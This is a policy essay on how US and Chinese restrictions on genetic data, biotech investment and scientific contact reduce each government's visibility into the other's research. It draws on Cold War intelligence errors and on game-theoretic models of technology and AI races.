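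Foreign organisations and foreign-controlled companies in China may not collect or store Chinese samples or send them abroad. They have to work through a Chinese institution, which must play a real part in the research and have full access to the records. Joint research needs government approval, but a company running a clinical trial to get a drug approved in China can usually just notify the authorities if the samples stay in the country.

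In China, anyone who wants to share genetic information with foreigners must first report it and give officials a copy. The information needs a security review if it includes gene sequences from more than 500 people, or if it concerns certain regions or families with important hereditary traits. The 2023 rules excluded clinical, imaging and protein data, so a foreign drug company can take ordinary trial results out of the country without this review, though China's general data laws still apply.

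Chinese authorities have punished collaborations that most Western scientists would consider routine. In 2018 the science ministry disclosed that it had penalised a BGI company and a Shanghai hospital over a study of depression in Chinese women with the University of Oxford. The company and the hospital had not obtained permission for the project, and the company had sent some of the data abroad over the internet.

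China restricted access to genetic data before the United States did, so supporters of the 2025 American rules can fairly say that the United States was catching up. Critics warn that American restrictions invite matching limits from China, and China could still tighten its rules in response, for example by ending its lighter treatment of clinical trials. But reopening the NIH databases would not by itself make any Chinese genomes available.

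### A joint project under both sets of rules

Suppose that a cancer centre in Houston, with an NIH grant, and a hospital in Shanghai want to know why a drug works better in one country than in the other. They would need to exchange several things:

| Exchange | American rules | Chinese rules |
|---|---|---|
| American samples to Shanghai | Banned, with three narrow exceptions | The joint project needs approval |
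| American genomes from NIH repositories to Shanghai | Banned | The joint project needs approval |
| Chinese samples to Houston | No ban in the data and sample rules | Export needs approval and a Chinese partner |
| Chinese genomes to Houston | No ban in the data and sample rules | Report and copy required, with a security review above 500 people |
| Summary results and papers | Allowed | Usually allowed |

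Each team could still analyse its own patients' data and compare conclusions with the other. But neither would work on the other's raw data, which can reveal a lot about a foreign laboratory. A Houston analyst who opens the Shanghai files can see details that published papers mostly omit, such as how carefully the hospital sequenced its samples, how many failed and what it did about errors.

The American rules block only data going to China, but they may also end the flow from China, because a Shanghai hospital has little reason to spend months seeking permission to send data if it will get none in return. The White House's proposed grant rule would go further by stopping the Houston centre from spending any of its grant on the project.

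### What companies disclose

Clinical trial registries are the easiest commercial source to use. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish trials that were not registered before recruiting patients. Chinese trials appear in the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov, in the Chinese Clinical Trial Registry and on a list kept by China's drug regulator. An entry usually gives the treatment, the sponsor, the hospitals and the number of patients. An analyst can use the entries to count the gene therapies China is testing and see how far each has progressed, but cannot learn from them how to make the therapies.

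In November 2018 the American journalist Antonio Regalado found Chinese registry documents that described a plan to edit a gene in human embryos. The scientist, He Jiankui, then announced that twin girls had already been born. Some American scientists had known about the work for months. According to the Associated Press, the Nobel laureate Craig Mello heard about the pregnancy in April 2018 and objected to the work in his reply. Others had discussed the plans with He. None of them raised a public alarm, and there is no sign that they told the US government. Mello learned of the experiment through personal contact seven months before Regalado found the registry documents, but neither he nor the others had a clear duty to report it.

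Licensing deals reveal more than registries. Before buying the right to develop a Chinese company's drug abroad, the buyer examines unpublished trial results and manufacturing records, and often visits the factory. Deals of this kind between Chinese companies and multinational drugmakers were worth about $136 billion in 2025, though much of the money in such deals is due only if the drugs succeed. Western companies therefore know a great deal about Chinese drug development, including some of the know-how, but confidentiality agreements usually prevent them from sharing it.

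American officials see similar material when a company asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a drug. The FDA receives detailed trial data, can inspect factories and hospitals in China, and publishes parts of its reviews after approval. In 2022 it declined to approve sintilimab, a Chinese cancer drug, after its advisers objected that the main trial had taken place only in China. FDA reviewers have direct knowledge of some Chinese laboratories, which few other American officials have. But the law protects trade secrets in the applications, and the reviewers' job is to judge the drug rather than the state of Chinese science.

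Investors learn about a whole company, not just the drug it wants to sell, and some sit on its board. Companies that sell shares in Hong Kong must also publish a prospectus describing their drugs and research.

These sources provide good information about medicines but little about most other research. Military institutes do not look for American investors, and a state laboratory that studies viruses may have nothing to license.

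### BIOSECURE and the loss of suppliers and customers

Congress passed a version of the BIOSECURE Act in December 2025 as part of the annual defence act. Davis Polk's *U.S. updates outbound investment rule, adopts BIOSECURE Act* (2025) describes it as a ban on federal contractors using certain Chinese biotechnology equipment. The law also covers services, as well as purchases made with federal grants and loans. It applies to "biotechnology companies of concern", which the Office of Management and Budget must list. Earlier drafts named BGI and the contract manufacturer WuXi AppTec, but the final text names no companies.

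The commission cites a 2024 survey in which 79% of American biopharmaceutical companies relied on WuXi AppTec or other companies based in China for some part of their manufacturing. Customers like these send auditors to the factories, so they learn how well the factories work. The law doesn't restrict their private business, but a company with federal contracts may find it easier to drop a listed supplier than to separate its federal work from the rest, and its auditors would then stop visiting that supplier's factories.

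China would lose information as well. A contract manufacturer knows which drugs its American customers are developing, often years before the public does. The commission says WuXi AppTec has passed American intellectual property to the Chinese government. WuXi has denied wrongdoing. If the charge is true, fewer contracts would protect American secrets but also reduce what Americans know about Chinese factories.

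Selling equipment to China can be as informative as buying from it. In 2010, with a $1.5 billion loan from a Chinese state bank, BGI bought 128 advanced sequencers from the American company Illumina. Rozo says this gave BGI the largest sequencing capacity in the world, which Illumina could anticipate from BGI's orders. In 2013, with clearance from the US government's foreign investment committee, BGI bought Complete Genomics, an American maker of sequencing technology. BGI now makes its own machines, so American suppliers can no longer tell how much capacity it has.

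### The Treasury's investment proposal

The Treasury Department has restricted American investment in Chinese semiconductors, AI and quantum computing since January 2025. Investors must notify the department of some deals and may not make others. On 22 October 2026 the department proposed adding biotechnology and took comments until 7 December.

The Treasury's proposal would ban investments in biotechnology instead of requiring notification, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments in China* (2026). The ban would cover companies that use biological systems to produce dangerous pathogens or explosives, but also medicines, vaccines, biofuels or new materials. It would also cover makers of brain-computer interfaces and certain manufacturing equipment. Read literally, the section on medicines would cover much of the Chinese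 drug industry. Investors also could not use the notification route for companies on the BIOSECURE list or on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

Licensing deals would remain legal, as Barrie (2026) reports in *US targets Chinese biotech investment, but licensing deals remain exempt*. Contract research would also be unaffected, according to the Chinese news outlet Caixin. The rule would cover many deals involving shares, including some "NewCos". NewCos are companies set up outside China to develop a Chinese drug, often with American investors' money and with the Chinese inventor as a shareholder. Chinese drugmakers expect their licensing boom to continue, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Drug Licensing Boom Seen Intact as Proposed US Curbs Cloud Equity Deals* (2026).

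Americans would therefore still see the drugs that Chinese companies choose to sell, but less of the companies' other work. Owens and Bettelheim (2026), in *1 big thing*, report that Western drug companies have invested tens of billions of dollars in Chinese biotechnology, so the proposal could cut off much inside knowledge of the industry.

The government might also learn less. The commission found that Washington lacks a clear picture of American investment in Chinese biotechnology. Experts told it that about a fifth of transactions involving American investment in China have no reported value. It recommended that investors notify the Treasury of relevant deals, and that the department report to Congress after a year so that Congress could decide what else to screen or ban. The Treasury has skipped that step. Investors notify officials when they make a permitted deal, but a ban produces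 no such record because law-abiding investors don't make the deal.

The US Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) mentions that venture capital firms, banks and individuals submitted about 100 notifications concerning semiconductors and AI under the existing programme in roughly 21 months. That is not many, but officials learn from each one which Chinese company an American thought worth backing. The proposal would reduce this source of information in AI as well, by banning investment in any Chinese company that develops an AI system.

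Supporters of the proposal care more about where the money goes. Representative John Moolenaar, in a statement from the Select Committee on the CCP (2026), called it a step towards researching and making Americans' medicines in America. He said American companies should not boost Chinese biotechnology while laboratories at home stand empty. A reader could accept this industrial argument and still regret the lost information.

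Opponents object mainly to the breadth of the ban. *U.S. Curbs on China Investments Put Biotech Innovation at Risk* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, quotes Michael Becker of the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, who saw "little justification for treating ordinary pharmaceutical development as a prohibited technology". It also reports that China's commerce ministry called the proposal discriminatory. A narrower rule on pathogens, explosives and military uses would preserve most of what commercial ties reveal about medical research in China, while still stopping American money from reaching the riskiest work.

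### What American funding revealed about research in Wuhan

American-funded research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology is an unusually well-documented test of whether collaboration lets a government see foreign research. In 2014 NIH gave a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, to study the risk that bat coronaviruses would infect people. EcoHealth passed about $600,000 to the Wuhan institute through a subaward, in which the main recipient pays a partner and is responsible for supervising it.

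EcoHealth's staff met the institute's scientists in person at least 20 times between June 2014 and December 2019 and travelled to Wuhan at least once a year, according to a government audit quoted in The Daily Wire's *Federal Watchdog Slams Fauci's Agency And EcoHealth Over Deal With Wuhan Lab*. They also phoned and emailed often. NIH, however, relied largely on EcoHealth's annual progress reports.

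The fourth and fifth of those reports did reveal important experiments, in which scientists infected mice with modified bat coronaviruses. NIH had told EcoHealth to stop and report at once if a modified virus grew more than ten times as well as its parent. NIH later concluded from the fifth report that EcoHealth should have notified it immediately. EcoHealth disputed that the experiment had shown enhanced growth.

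The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, found in *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor...* (2023) that NIH did not follow up on EcoHealth's missing fifth report until nearly two years after it was due. EcoHealth said it had tried to submit the report in July 2019, but the auditors found no evidence that it had completed the upload. They concluded that NIH had missed opportunities to understand the research and act sooner. The auditors did not assess the science itself.

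The relationship broke down after the COVID-19 outbreak. NIH terminated the grant in April 2020 and, according to the inspector general, did not follow its own procedures. The Intercept (2023) reports that NIH later reinstated the grant and immediately suspended it. In July 2021, Lauer (2021), the NIH official in charge of outside grants, demanded records including subaward agreements and audit reports. That November, NIH also asked for the Wuhan institute's laboratory notebooks and electronic files on the experiments. EcoHealth forwarded the request but could not obtain the notebooks or files, and NIH ended the Wuhan subaward in August 2022.

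The inspector general found that the institute had cooperated with EcoHealth's monitoring for several years but stopped after the outbreak. American funding came with a contractual right to see the records, but they were in China and NIH could not enforce that right. Regular copies of the notebooks, obtained while the institute was still cooperating, would have been more useful than that right.

Without the grant, NIH would have had no progress reports and might not have known which experiments to ask about. Critics of such projects can still say that collaboration failed when the US government most needed information, but much of the failure was American. NIH did not chase an overdue report on work it had identified as risky, even though EcoHealth's staff were in Wuhan every year.

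NIH supervised other foreign research poorly too. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health Did Not Receive 81 of 109 Required...* found that NIH had not received most of the required audits. In the 2022 fiscal year, NIH gave about $257 million to 224 foreign recipients. *Federal Research*, by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, examined American funding of three Chinese institutions, including the one in Wuhan. It concluded that NIH could strengthen its oversight by assessing the risks itself without waiting for longer-term reforms.

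In 2023 HHS barred the Wuhan institute from federal funding for ten years, and in January 2025 it barred EcoHealth for five. On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other countries of concern. Such research makes a pathogen more infectious or more harmful. The same month, NIH said it would stop using foreign subawards in their existing form and set up a system to fund and track foreign partners directly.

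Direct funding could fix one weakness of the Wuhan arrangement, since partners would report directly to NIH instead of through an American organisation. It will not help with dangerous pathogen research in China, because the president's order bars US funding for it. Chinese laboratories can continue these experiments with Chinese money, without having to report to NIH.

### What the biotechnology commission says about intelligence

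The commission had better access than most outsiders, consulting more than 1,800 people and reviewing classified material. Even so, Rozo told Congress's US-China commission in February 2024 that it was difficult to fully assess where the United States stood against China in AI or biotechnology. About a year later, the commission reversed its overall judgement, from believing that the United States was still ahead to believing that the country was falling behind in key areas.

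China may have advanced that fast, or the commission may have learned about earlier progress. Either would be a reason to watch Chinese biotechnology more closely. But the commission also has a reason to stress the danger, because it wants Congress to spend at least $15 billion on the field.

The commission asks Congress to give intelligence agencies the resources to make foreign biotechnology a priority. The CIA, the FBI, the National Security Agency and others would regularly tell congressional committees what they need and which other work would suffer if they moved people to biotechnology. Congress had already ordered a strategy on how foreign adversaries use the technology, and the commission urges the agencies to finish it and carry it out.

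Collecting more data would not be enough, because few national security staff are trained to interpret it. The commission reports that these staff have limited opportunities to learn about biotechnology, and proposes courses at the National Intelligence University. It also says no single federal agency uses data to assess the whole field at home and abroad. It would give that job to a new Office of Global Competition Analysis, which could combine classified, public and commercial information, including facts that companies do not publish. For example, the office could ask a drugmaker what it saw in a Shanghai factory, a task that nobody is currently assigned.

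The commission also wants to keep American data, money and advanced equipment away from China. It admits that export controls suit biotechnology less well than semiconductors, because much of biotechnology's value lies in people, data and industrial processes, which are hard to contain. These are also hard to observe from a distance, and intelligence agencies would have to learn about them while the American scientists, investors and auditors who used to see them firsthand lose much of their access.

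## How missing information changes risk assessment

A government that can no longer observe a foreign laboratory must still judge the risk it poses, often from only a few reports followed by a long silence. That silence is reassuring only if a laboratory with a dangerous capability would probably have revealed it by now. Research restrictions can make the silence less reassuring, because they can lead a rival's laboratory to keep quiet about a capability it would otherwise have revealed.

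### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A government thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival's laboratory can make a certain virus spread more easily. This is its prior, its estimate before seeing new evidence. It reads the laboratory's papers for a year and finds nothing about the virus. The example assumes that a laboratory with this capability would, with probability q, have published something that revealed it, and that a laboratory without the capability never falsely claims to have it.

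Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives the chance that the silent laboratory is capable:

P(capable | silence) = 0.3 × (1 − q) ÷ [0.3 × (1 − q) + 0.7]

The part before the division sign is the chance that the laboratory is capable and silent. The part after it is the total chance of silence, which includes the 70% chance that the laboratory has nothing to reveal. The arithmetic is easier to follow with 1,000 imaginary laboratories:

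| | Open rival (q = 0.8) | Guarded rival (q = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Capable, publishes | 240 | 60 |
| Capable, silent | 60 | 240 |
| Not capable, silent | 700 | 700 |
| All silent laboratories | 760 | 940 |
| Share of silent laboratories that are capable | 60 ÷ 760 = 7.9% | 240 ÷ 940 = 25.5% |

A year of silence from a rival lowers the chance from 30% to about 8% if the rival is usually open about its research, but only to about 26% if it is usually guarded.

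Now suppose the government can stockpile a vaccine that costs 10 and completely prevents the loss of 60 it would suffer if the laboratory is capable. Without the vaccine, the expected loss is 60 times the chance that the laboratory is capable, so the vaccine is worth buying when that chance is above 10 ÷ 60, or about 17%. After a silent year, the government should skip the vaccine if the rival is open and buy it if the rival is guarded.

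With an open rival, the government buys the vaccine in the 24% of cases where it reads a revealing paper. In another 6% of cases the rival is capable but silent, and the government suffers the loss:

0.24 × 10 + 0.06 × 60 = 2.4 + 3.6 = 6

If the rival is guarded, nothing in the journals could change the government's decision. It buys the vaccine whether or not it reads them, so the cost is always 10.

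A restriction on scientific contact might make the rival publish less but also slow its research. Suppose it lowers q from 0.8 to 0.2 and lowers the prior from 30% to p. If p is small enough for the government to skip the vaccine after a silent year, the expected cost is

0.2p × 10 + 0.8p × 60 = 50p

The expected loss equals the original 6 when p is 12%, so the government is better off on this decision only if the restriction cuts the prior from 30% to below 12%. Cutting it to 20% would not be enough, because the expected loss would still be 10.

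These results depend on the generous assumptions that the vaccine works perfectly, the government cares only about average cost, and the restriction has no other effects. If the restriction also prevented harms that no vaccine could stop, it would not have to slow the rival as much to be worthwhile. If the vaccine cost 4, the government would buy it even after hearing nothing from an open rival, so losing the information would not affect this decision.

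The example also assumes that the government knows q. If publishing became rarer and the government did not notice, it would keep treating silence as reassuring and skip the vaccine. Its expected cost would be 0.06 × 10 + 0.24 × 60, or 15. If it wrongly thought an open rival was guarded, it would always buy the vaccine and pay 10 instead of 6. During the Cold War, American intelligence made errors in both directions about the Soviet Union.

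### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and within weeks it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That December, American intelligence agencies judged that it could have 500 ICBMs ready for use by mid-1960 to mid-1961. They had lowered their forecast by February 1960, but it was still far too high. Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history, compare it with later counts:

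| Date | Actual number of Soviet ICBM launchers | Agencies' joint forecast | US Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The agencies knew a good deal about the missile itself. They monitored the Soviet test range and were confident that they detected nearly every successful launch, so they could treat a low count as evidence about the programme. A panel of experts had expected 30 to 40 tests by the summer of 1959. When it counted only 25, it concluded, with good reason, that the Soviet Union was not running a crash programme.

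American intelligence estimators had limited knowledge of where the Soviet Union was deploying missiles because U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country. In spring 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range. The CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), a file built around a 1968 talking paper, records that the estimators decided they could not take a lack of firm evidence of deployment to mean that there was no deployment.

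That was true, but the lack of evidence should still have lowered their estimate. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, calculated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers, as well as many factories. The launch sites might have been in unphotographed territory, but such an effort could hardly have left no visible signs. According to Parkinson and Potter, the absence of these signs baffled the analysts, who could not explain it away.

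The most important missing fact was a Soviet decision, probably made in 1958, to deploy very few of the first ICBMs and wait for a better model. The first missile was huge and used fuel that could not stay in its tanks for long. It worked well in tests, so the Americans assumed the Soviet Union would build it in large numbers.

American analysts also had to deal with false reports. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June accepted this as fact. Unlike a report in the invented example, which always proves that the rival is capable, Khrushchev's claim proved nothing, since he had good reason to make it whether or not it was true.

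Where evidence was missing, institutional interests shaped the estimates. In the August 1960 US estimate, the Air Force forecast 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963, while the Army and Navy forecast 200. Parkinson and Potter write that the estimate's 36 dissenting footnotes supported the short-term interests of the individual services. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence but came closer to the truth about ICBMs, so missing information was not the only cause of the American error.

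New sources settled the matter within about a year. An American Corona satellite returned the first usable photographs of the Soviet Union in August 1960. In April 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer, told British and American case officers that the missile gap was a hoax. Tests of a second Soviet ICBM suggested that the first would soon be obsolete. By September 1961 the agencies estimated that there were 10 to 25 launchers, which was still slightly too high.

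Scientific contact probably could not have prevented the mistake. Few people knew about the decision to wait, and the Soviet Union kept even the names of its leading rocket designers secret. An American engineer who met one might have learned how awkward the missile was to deploy, but not how many the army had ordered. Sputnik, the most visible Soviet scientific achievement, made the error worse because estimators took it as a sign of rapid progress in missiles generally.

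### Biopreparat

With biological weapons, American intelligence made the opposite mistake. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them and then expanded its programme. At its height, it employed about 65,000 people at 40 to 50 sites, according to *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (Smithson, 2025). Just under 40 of the sites belonged to Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation founded in 1973. Many of its sites also made real medicines and veterinary products.

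These figures rely heavily on former staff's accounts. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that the Soviet records from the time are still classified and that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to know about top-level decisions. The CIA and the Pentagon thought that Ken Alibek, the programme's most senior defector, exaggerated how much the plants could produce, but Western visitors later found enormous fermenters there.

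In 1969 the CIA judged that Soviet commanders were sceptical of biological weapons because their effects were slow and hard to predict. American analysts also looked for a programme that resembled their own. In 1957 they had photographs of Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea, which captured German files had already described as a biological test site. A 1965 report did not classify the island as one, partly because its test grids looked small compared with American ones and it lacked a sophisticated airstrip. The Soviet Union was in fact using the island for its open-air tests.

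In *Under the Microscope*, a Stanford undergraduate thesis based on declassified documents, Zabrocka (2013) concluded that US analysts underestimated the Soviet biological weapons program mainly because they could not tell whether research was peaceful or military. The US Defense Intelligence Agency called the two kinds of disease research "virtually indistinguishable". Zabrocka also blamed the low priority given to the issue and the assumption that Soviet leaders thought like American ones.

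In the 1980s, reviews of Soviet scientific papers led American agencies to conclude, correctly, that the Soviet Union was trying to engineer more dangerous microbes. But Doug MacEachin, the CIA's arms control chief, said these estimates "never had a whole lot of credibility" because they too often went beyond the evidence.

More contact with Soviet biologists might have helped, but the programme's managers had prepared for it. Smithson describes four levels of secrecy. Scientists at the second level were told that their work was purely defensive, and only those at the third learned that it was for offensive weapons. Managers told staff not to discuss their work with neighbouring laboratories and let only a few trusted scientists travel abroad. Many of the Soviet biologists a foreigner could meet would not have known about the offensive weapons work.

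Contact also helped spread a false explanation. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'* reports that a Soviet delegation persuaded many Western scientists of this explanation when it brought autopsy records and photographs to the United States in 1988.

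Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, was among those inclined to believe the Soviet account. *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, 1988) appeared in a newsletter that called on the United States and the Soviet Union to open their biological defence facilities to visiting scientists. The Soviet delegation had chosen what Americans saw in 1988. After the Soviet collapse, Meselson led a team to Sverdlovsk that gathered its own evidence, interviewing victims' families and finding that most of the victims had been directly downwind of the laboratory.

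Travel and visits eventually exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, an institute director, defected in 1989 by walking into the British embassy in Paris during a visit to France. After months of negotiation, British and American experts toured several Soviet laboratories in January 1991. Staff had hidden equipment and memorised cover stories, but the visitors noticed chambers for testing aerosols and containment far stricter than the work described to them required. They left more suspicious than they had arrived (Hoffman, 2010, *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*).

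These experts could see things that satellites could not, but Pasechnik had already told their governments where to look. Without him, ordinary scientific visits would probably have raised suspicions but proved nothing. Earlier suspicions could still have been valuable if they had persuaded the CIA to give biology a higher priority.

The Soviet Union misread the United States as well. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes an American deception campaign in the late 1960s that falsely suggested the United States had a secret biological weapons programme. The campaign may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans never gave up these weapons. Historians have found no mention of it in the available Politburo records, so its influence is uncertain.

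### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

Accurate information would have corrected both American errors. But knowing more about a rival can make a government more reckless, particularly if it learns that the rival is close behind.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

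In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues find the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level.

They compare three cases. Teams know nobody's capability, not even their own; or each knows only its own; or everyone knows everyone's. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

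| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Nobody's known | Only own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In a model of an AI race between competing teams, the risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Teams that know only their own capability take risks when they are weak. When everyone's capability is public, the leader sets its level of safety precautions equal to its lead divided by the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. If the runner-up is very close, the leader takes almost no precautions.

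Governments can't really choose complete ignorance, because a country usually has some idea of how good its own laboratories are. Armstrong and colleagues defend this case by arguing that AI researchers in 2013 did not know how hard the problem was or which approach would work. Developers now test and compare their models constantly, so comparing the last two columns is more useful. In that comparison, public information is safer in the third row, where enmity is lower and teams differ little in skill, and more dangerous in three other rows.

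The model's strongest assumption is that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced it with one that leaves room for luck. In their two-state race, each state's performance k is again its capability minus its safety, and state i beats state j with probability

e^(m·kᵢ) ÷ [e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ)]

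Here e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not enmity, and m is "decisiveness", or how reliably the better performer wins. A state that leads by 0.1 has a 52% chance of winning when m is 1 and a 99% chance when m is 50.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is riskier than private information only when decisiveness is high, meaning that winning depends more on a state's lead than on luck. With public information, states compete less if they learn they are far apart but cut corners if they learn they are close. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners gains a state little, so the reduction in competition outweighs the added risk. In the high-enmity example they plot, public information becomes riskier at a decisiveness of m = 6, where a lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 65% chance of winning.

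Even when public information is riskier, the difference may be small. If the better performer always wins, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a disaster risk of about 49% in that example, whether or not the states can see each other's capabilities.

The decisiveness of real research is a matter of judgement. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low when scientists are still looking for an approach that works, and high when a new technology improves on an existing one. Much of AI development may now be closer to improving an existing technology, because developers can partly predict how additional computing power will improve their systems. Research on a new kind of pathogen may be closer to the search for an approach that works.

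#### How well the models fit

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile gap as an example. They say the United States built up its missiles quickly because it believed it was behind, and might not have done so if Soviet leaders had backed up their claims. But Khrushchev had only four launchers to show. If Americans had seen them, they would have known they were ahead, and by the model's logic they could have slowed down. The case is also about how many missiles each side built, whereas the model is about how carefully a state develops a new technology.

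The atomic bomb fits the model better. Edward Teller, a physicist on the American project, feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and he wanted more time for calculations and tests. The government pressed on, partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Haste would have been harder to justify if the government had known that Germany was far behind.

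However, learning that the gap is large may not always calm a race. In an earlier model, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a country that is behind holds back from using a risky technology if its rivals are only moderately hostile. When hostility is high, a wider gap raises the danger, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the results. A government that thinks defeat would be ruinous may prefer a reckless gamble to certain defeat.

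In both information models, the competitors have the same kind of information, so the models can't show the effect of a one-sided restriction, in which the United States sees less of China while China still reads American papers. They also cover only information about capability. A country might feel less pressure to cut its own precautions if it could inspect its rival's and found them better than it had feared, but the models don't test this.

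Armstrong and colleagues leave agreements out of their analysis, though they acknowledge that secrecy can make a deal between competitors harder to reach by getting in the way of trust. Barnett and Scher describe how countries could keep AI development slow by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. They think this could be stable only if each side can see what the other is doing, since a government can't deter a project it doesn't know about. Sabotage could itself lead to war, so this doesn't show that visibility makes the world safe.

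The models give governments a reason to be careful about revealing how close a race is, especially when a small lead decides it. They give governments a weaker reason to stop monitoring their rivals, because a government that cannot see its rival's progress may still believe the race is close.

### Why it is hard to tell whether controls work

A government that restricts exports or research contact hopes to slow its rival down, and needs to know whether it has succeeded. But the same restriction can make the rival more secretive, and from outside the two effects look alike:

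observed progress = actual progress × share disclosed

Suppose a rival builds ten advanced computers a year and discloses eight. After new export controls, outsiders see only four. If the rival still discloses 80% of its machines, it built five, and the controls may have halved its output. If it now discloses only 40%, it still built ten, and the controls reduced disclosure but not production.

For years before LineShine's debut, China's best supercomputers were missing from the TOP500, so the list understated the country's computing capacity. The problem is worse for AI computers, because even the best public dataset misses most of the world's capacity. If the dataset's coverage of a country rose from 15% to 20%, the country's recorded capacity would grow by a third even if it had added no chips.

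Foreign governments and companies also choose what to disclose. A government that wants foreign controls lifted has reason to publicise what its scientists achieve despite them, and to keep quiet about failures and delays. Officials who rely on such announcements might relax a control that is working. A company that fears new controls has reason to hide its progress. Officials who see little progress may conclude that the controls are working and keep them after they have stopped working.

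People can fit almost any observation to the policy they already prefer. If a Chinese laboratory announces a breakthrough, supporters of research controls can argue that the controls are too weak, and critics that they are futile. If it announces nothing, supporters can say that the controls are working, and critics that they have pushed the research into secrecy. The American armed services similarly held on to their competing missile forecasts until the satellite photographs arrived.

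To measure the effect of a restriction, a government has to know what the rival achieved and estimate what it would have achieved without the restriction. Better visibility would help mainly with the first. Economists could make the estimate for the decline in US–China co-authorship by comparing the affected Chinese scientists with similar scientists who had worked with Europeans, since both groups kept publishing. The effect of chip controls is harder to measure because there is no obvious country that resembles China but can buy American chips freely, and much of what China does with its chips is secret.

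In the invented example of the guarded rival, the government is worried enough to take the precaution when the rival discloses nothing, and more worried when it discloses something, so nothing the government is likely to see would change its mind. An export control can last for the same reason. If tightening the control makes the rival disclose less, the government has even less evidence that could persuade it to relax the control. The control may still be the right policy, but the government can no longer tell whether it is.

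From 1961, US intelligence agencies could count Soviet missile launchers accurately because they had satellite images, which did not depend on Soviet disclosure. They had no comparable source for biological weapons. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the Soviet programme had broken the Biological Weapons Convention and promised to close it. Inspection visits ended two years later, and in 2016 Zilinskas wrote that the military biological institutes were still closed to outsiders. After a quarter of a century of diplomatic pressure, Western governments could not confirm that the programme had ended.

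Officials have similar trouble with AI. Many American controls are supposed to preserve a lead over China, but Barnett and Scher say researchers still have to work out how to measure that lead.

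## Ways to keep or replace visibility

The US government could learn more about Chinese research by allowing more contact between American and Chinese scientists, by asking China for access, or by making better use of documents, allies and spies. Each idea has supporters in Washington. Contact between scientists is the hardest to replace, and few of the proposals would restore much of it.

### Sorting research by risk

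Wagner and Simon would restrict dangerous research and give scientists clear permission for the rest. In their April 2026 brief for the Quincy Institute, they sort fields into green, yellow and red by three measures taken from the National Academies: the kind of harm a collaboration could cause, how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. A field is green if all three risks are low and yellow if at least one is elevated. It is red if two or more are high, or if the consequences would be catastrophic, however unlikely.

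Green fields, such as seismology and pure mathematics, would be fully open, and red ones would stay closed to foreigners. In yellow fields, a university's research security officer would judge each project with advice from government agencies. An outside body might keep a register of these projects, listing the institutions and the general subject. Officials could use the register to find Americans to ask about a Chinese laboratory. But Wagner and Simon want rules against using it for surveillance, so officials would probably have to rely on people volunteering information.

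Suppose a chemist in Illinois and a group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences want to use machine learning to find better battery materials. The likely harm is commercial, though batteries also have military uses. China could easily use the results, but they would probably improve only modestly on existing batteries. A yellow rating seems right on the three measures.

A cautious research security officer could also easily find grounds in the brief to refuse. The brief lists AI and energy storage among seven "boundary" fields, which it places in red until experts have divided them into smaller subjects. Even with a yellow label, the answer would be unclear. One passage limits yellow research to allies, which would exclude the Chinese group, but another urges Americans to seek out the world's leaders, including China, and chemistry is China's strongest field.

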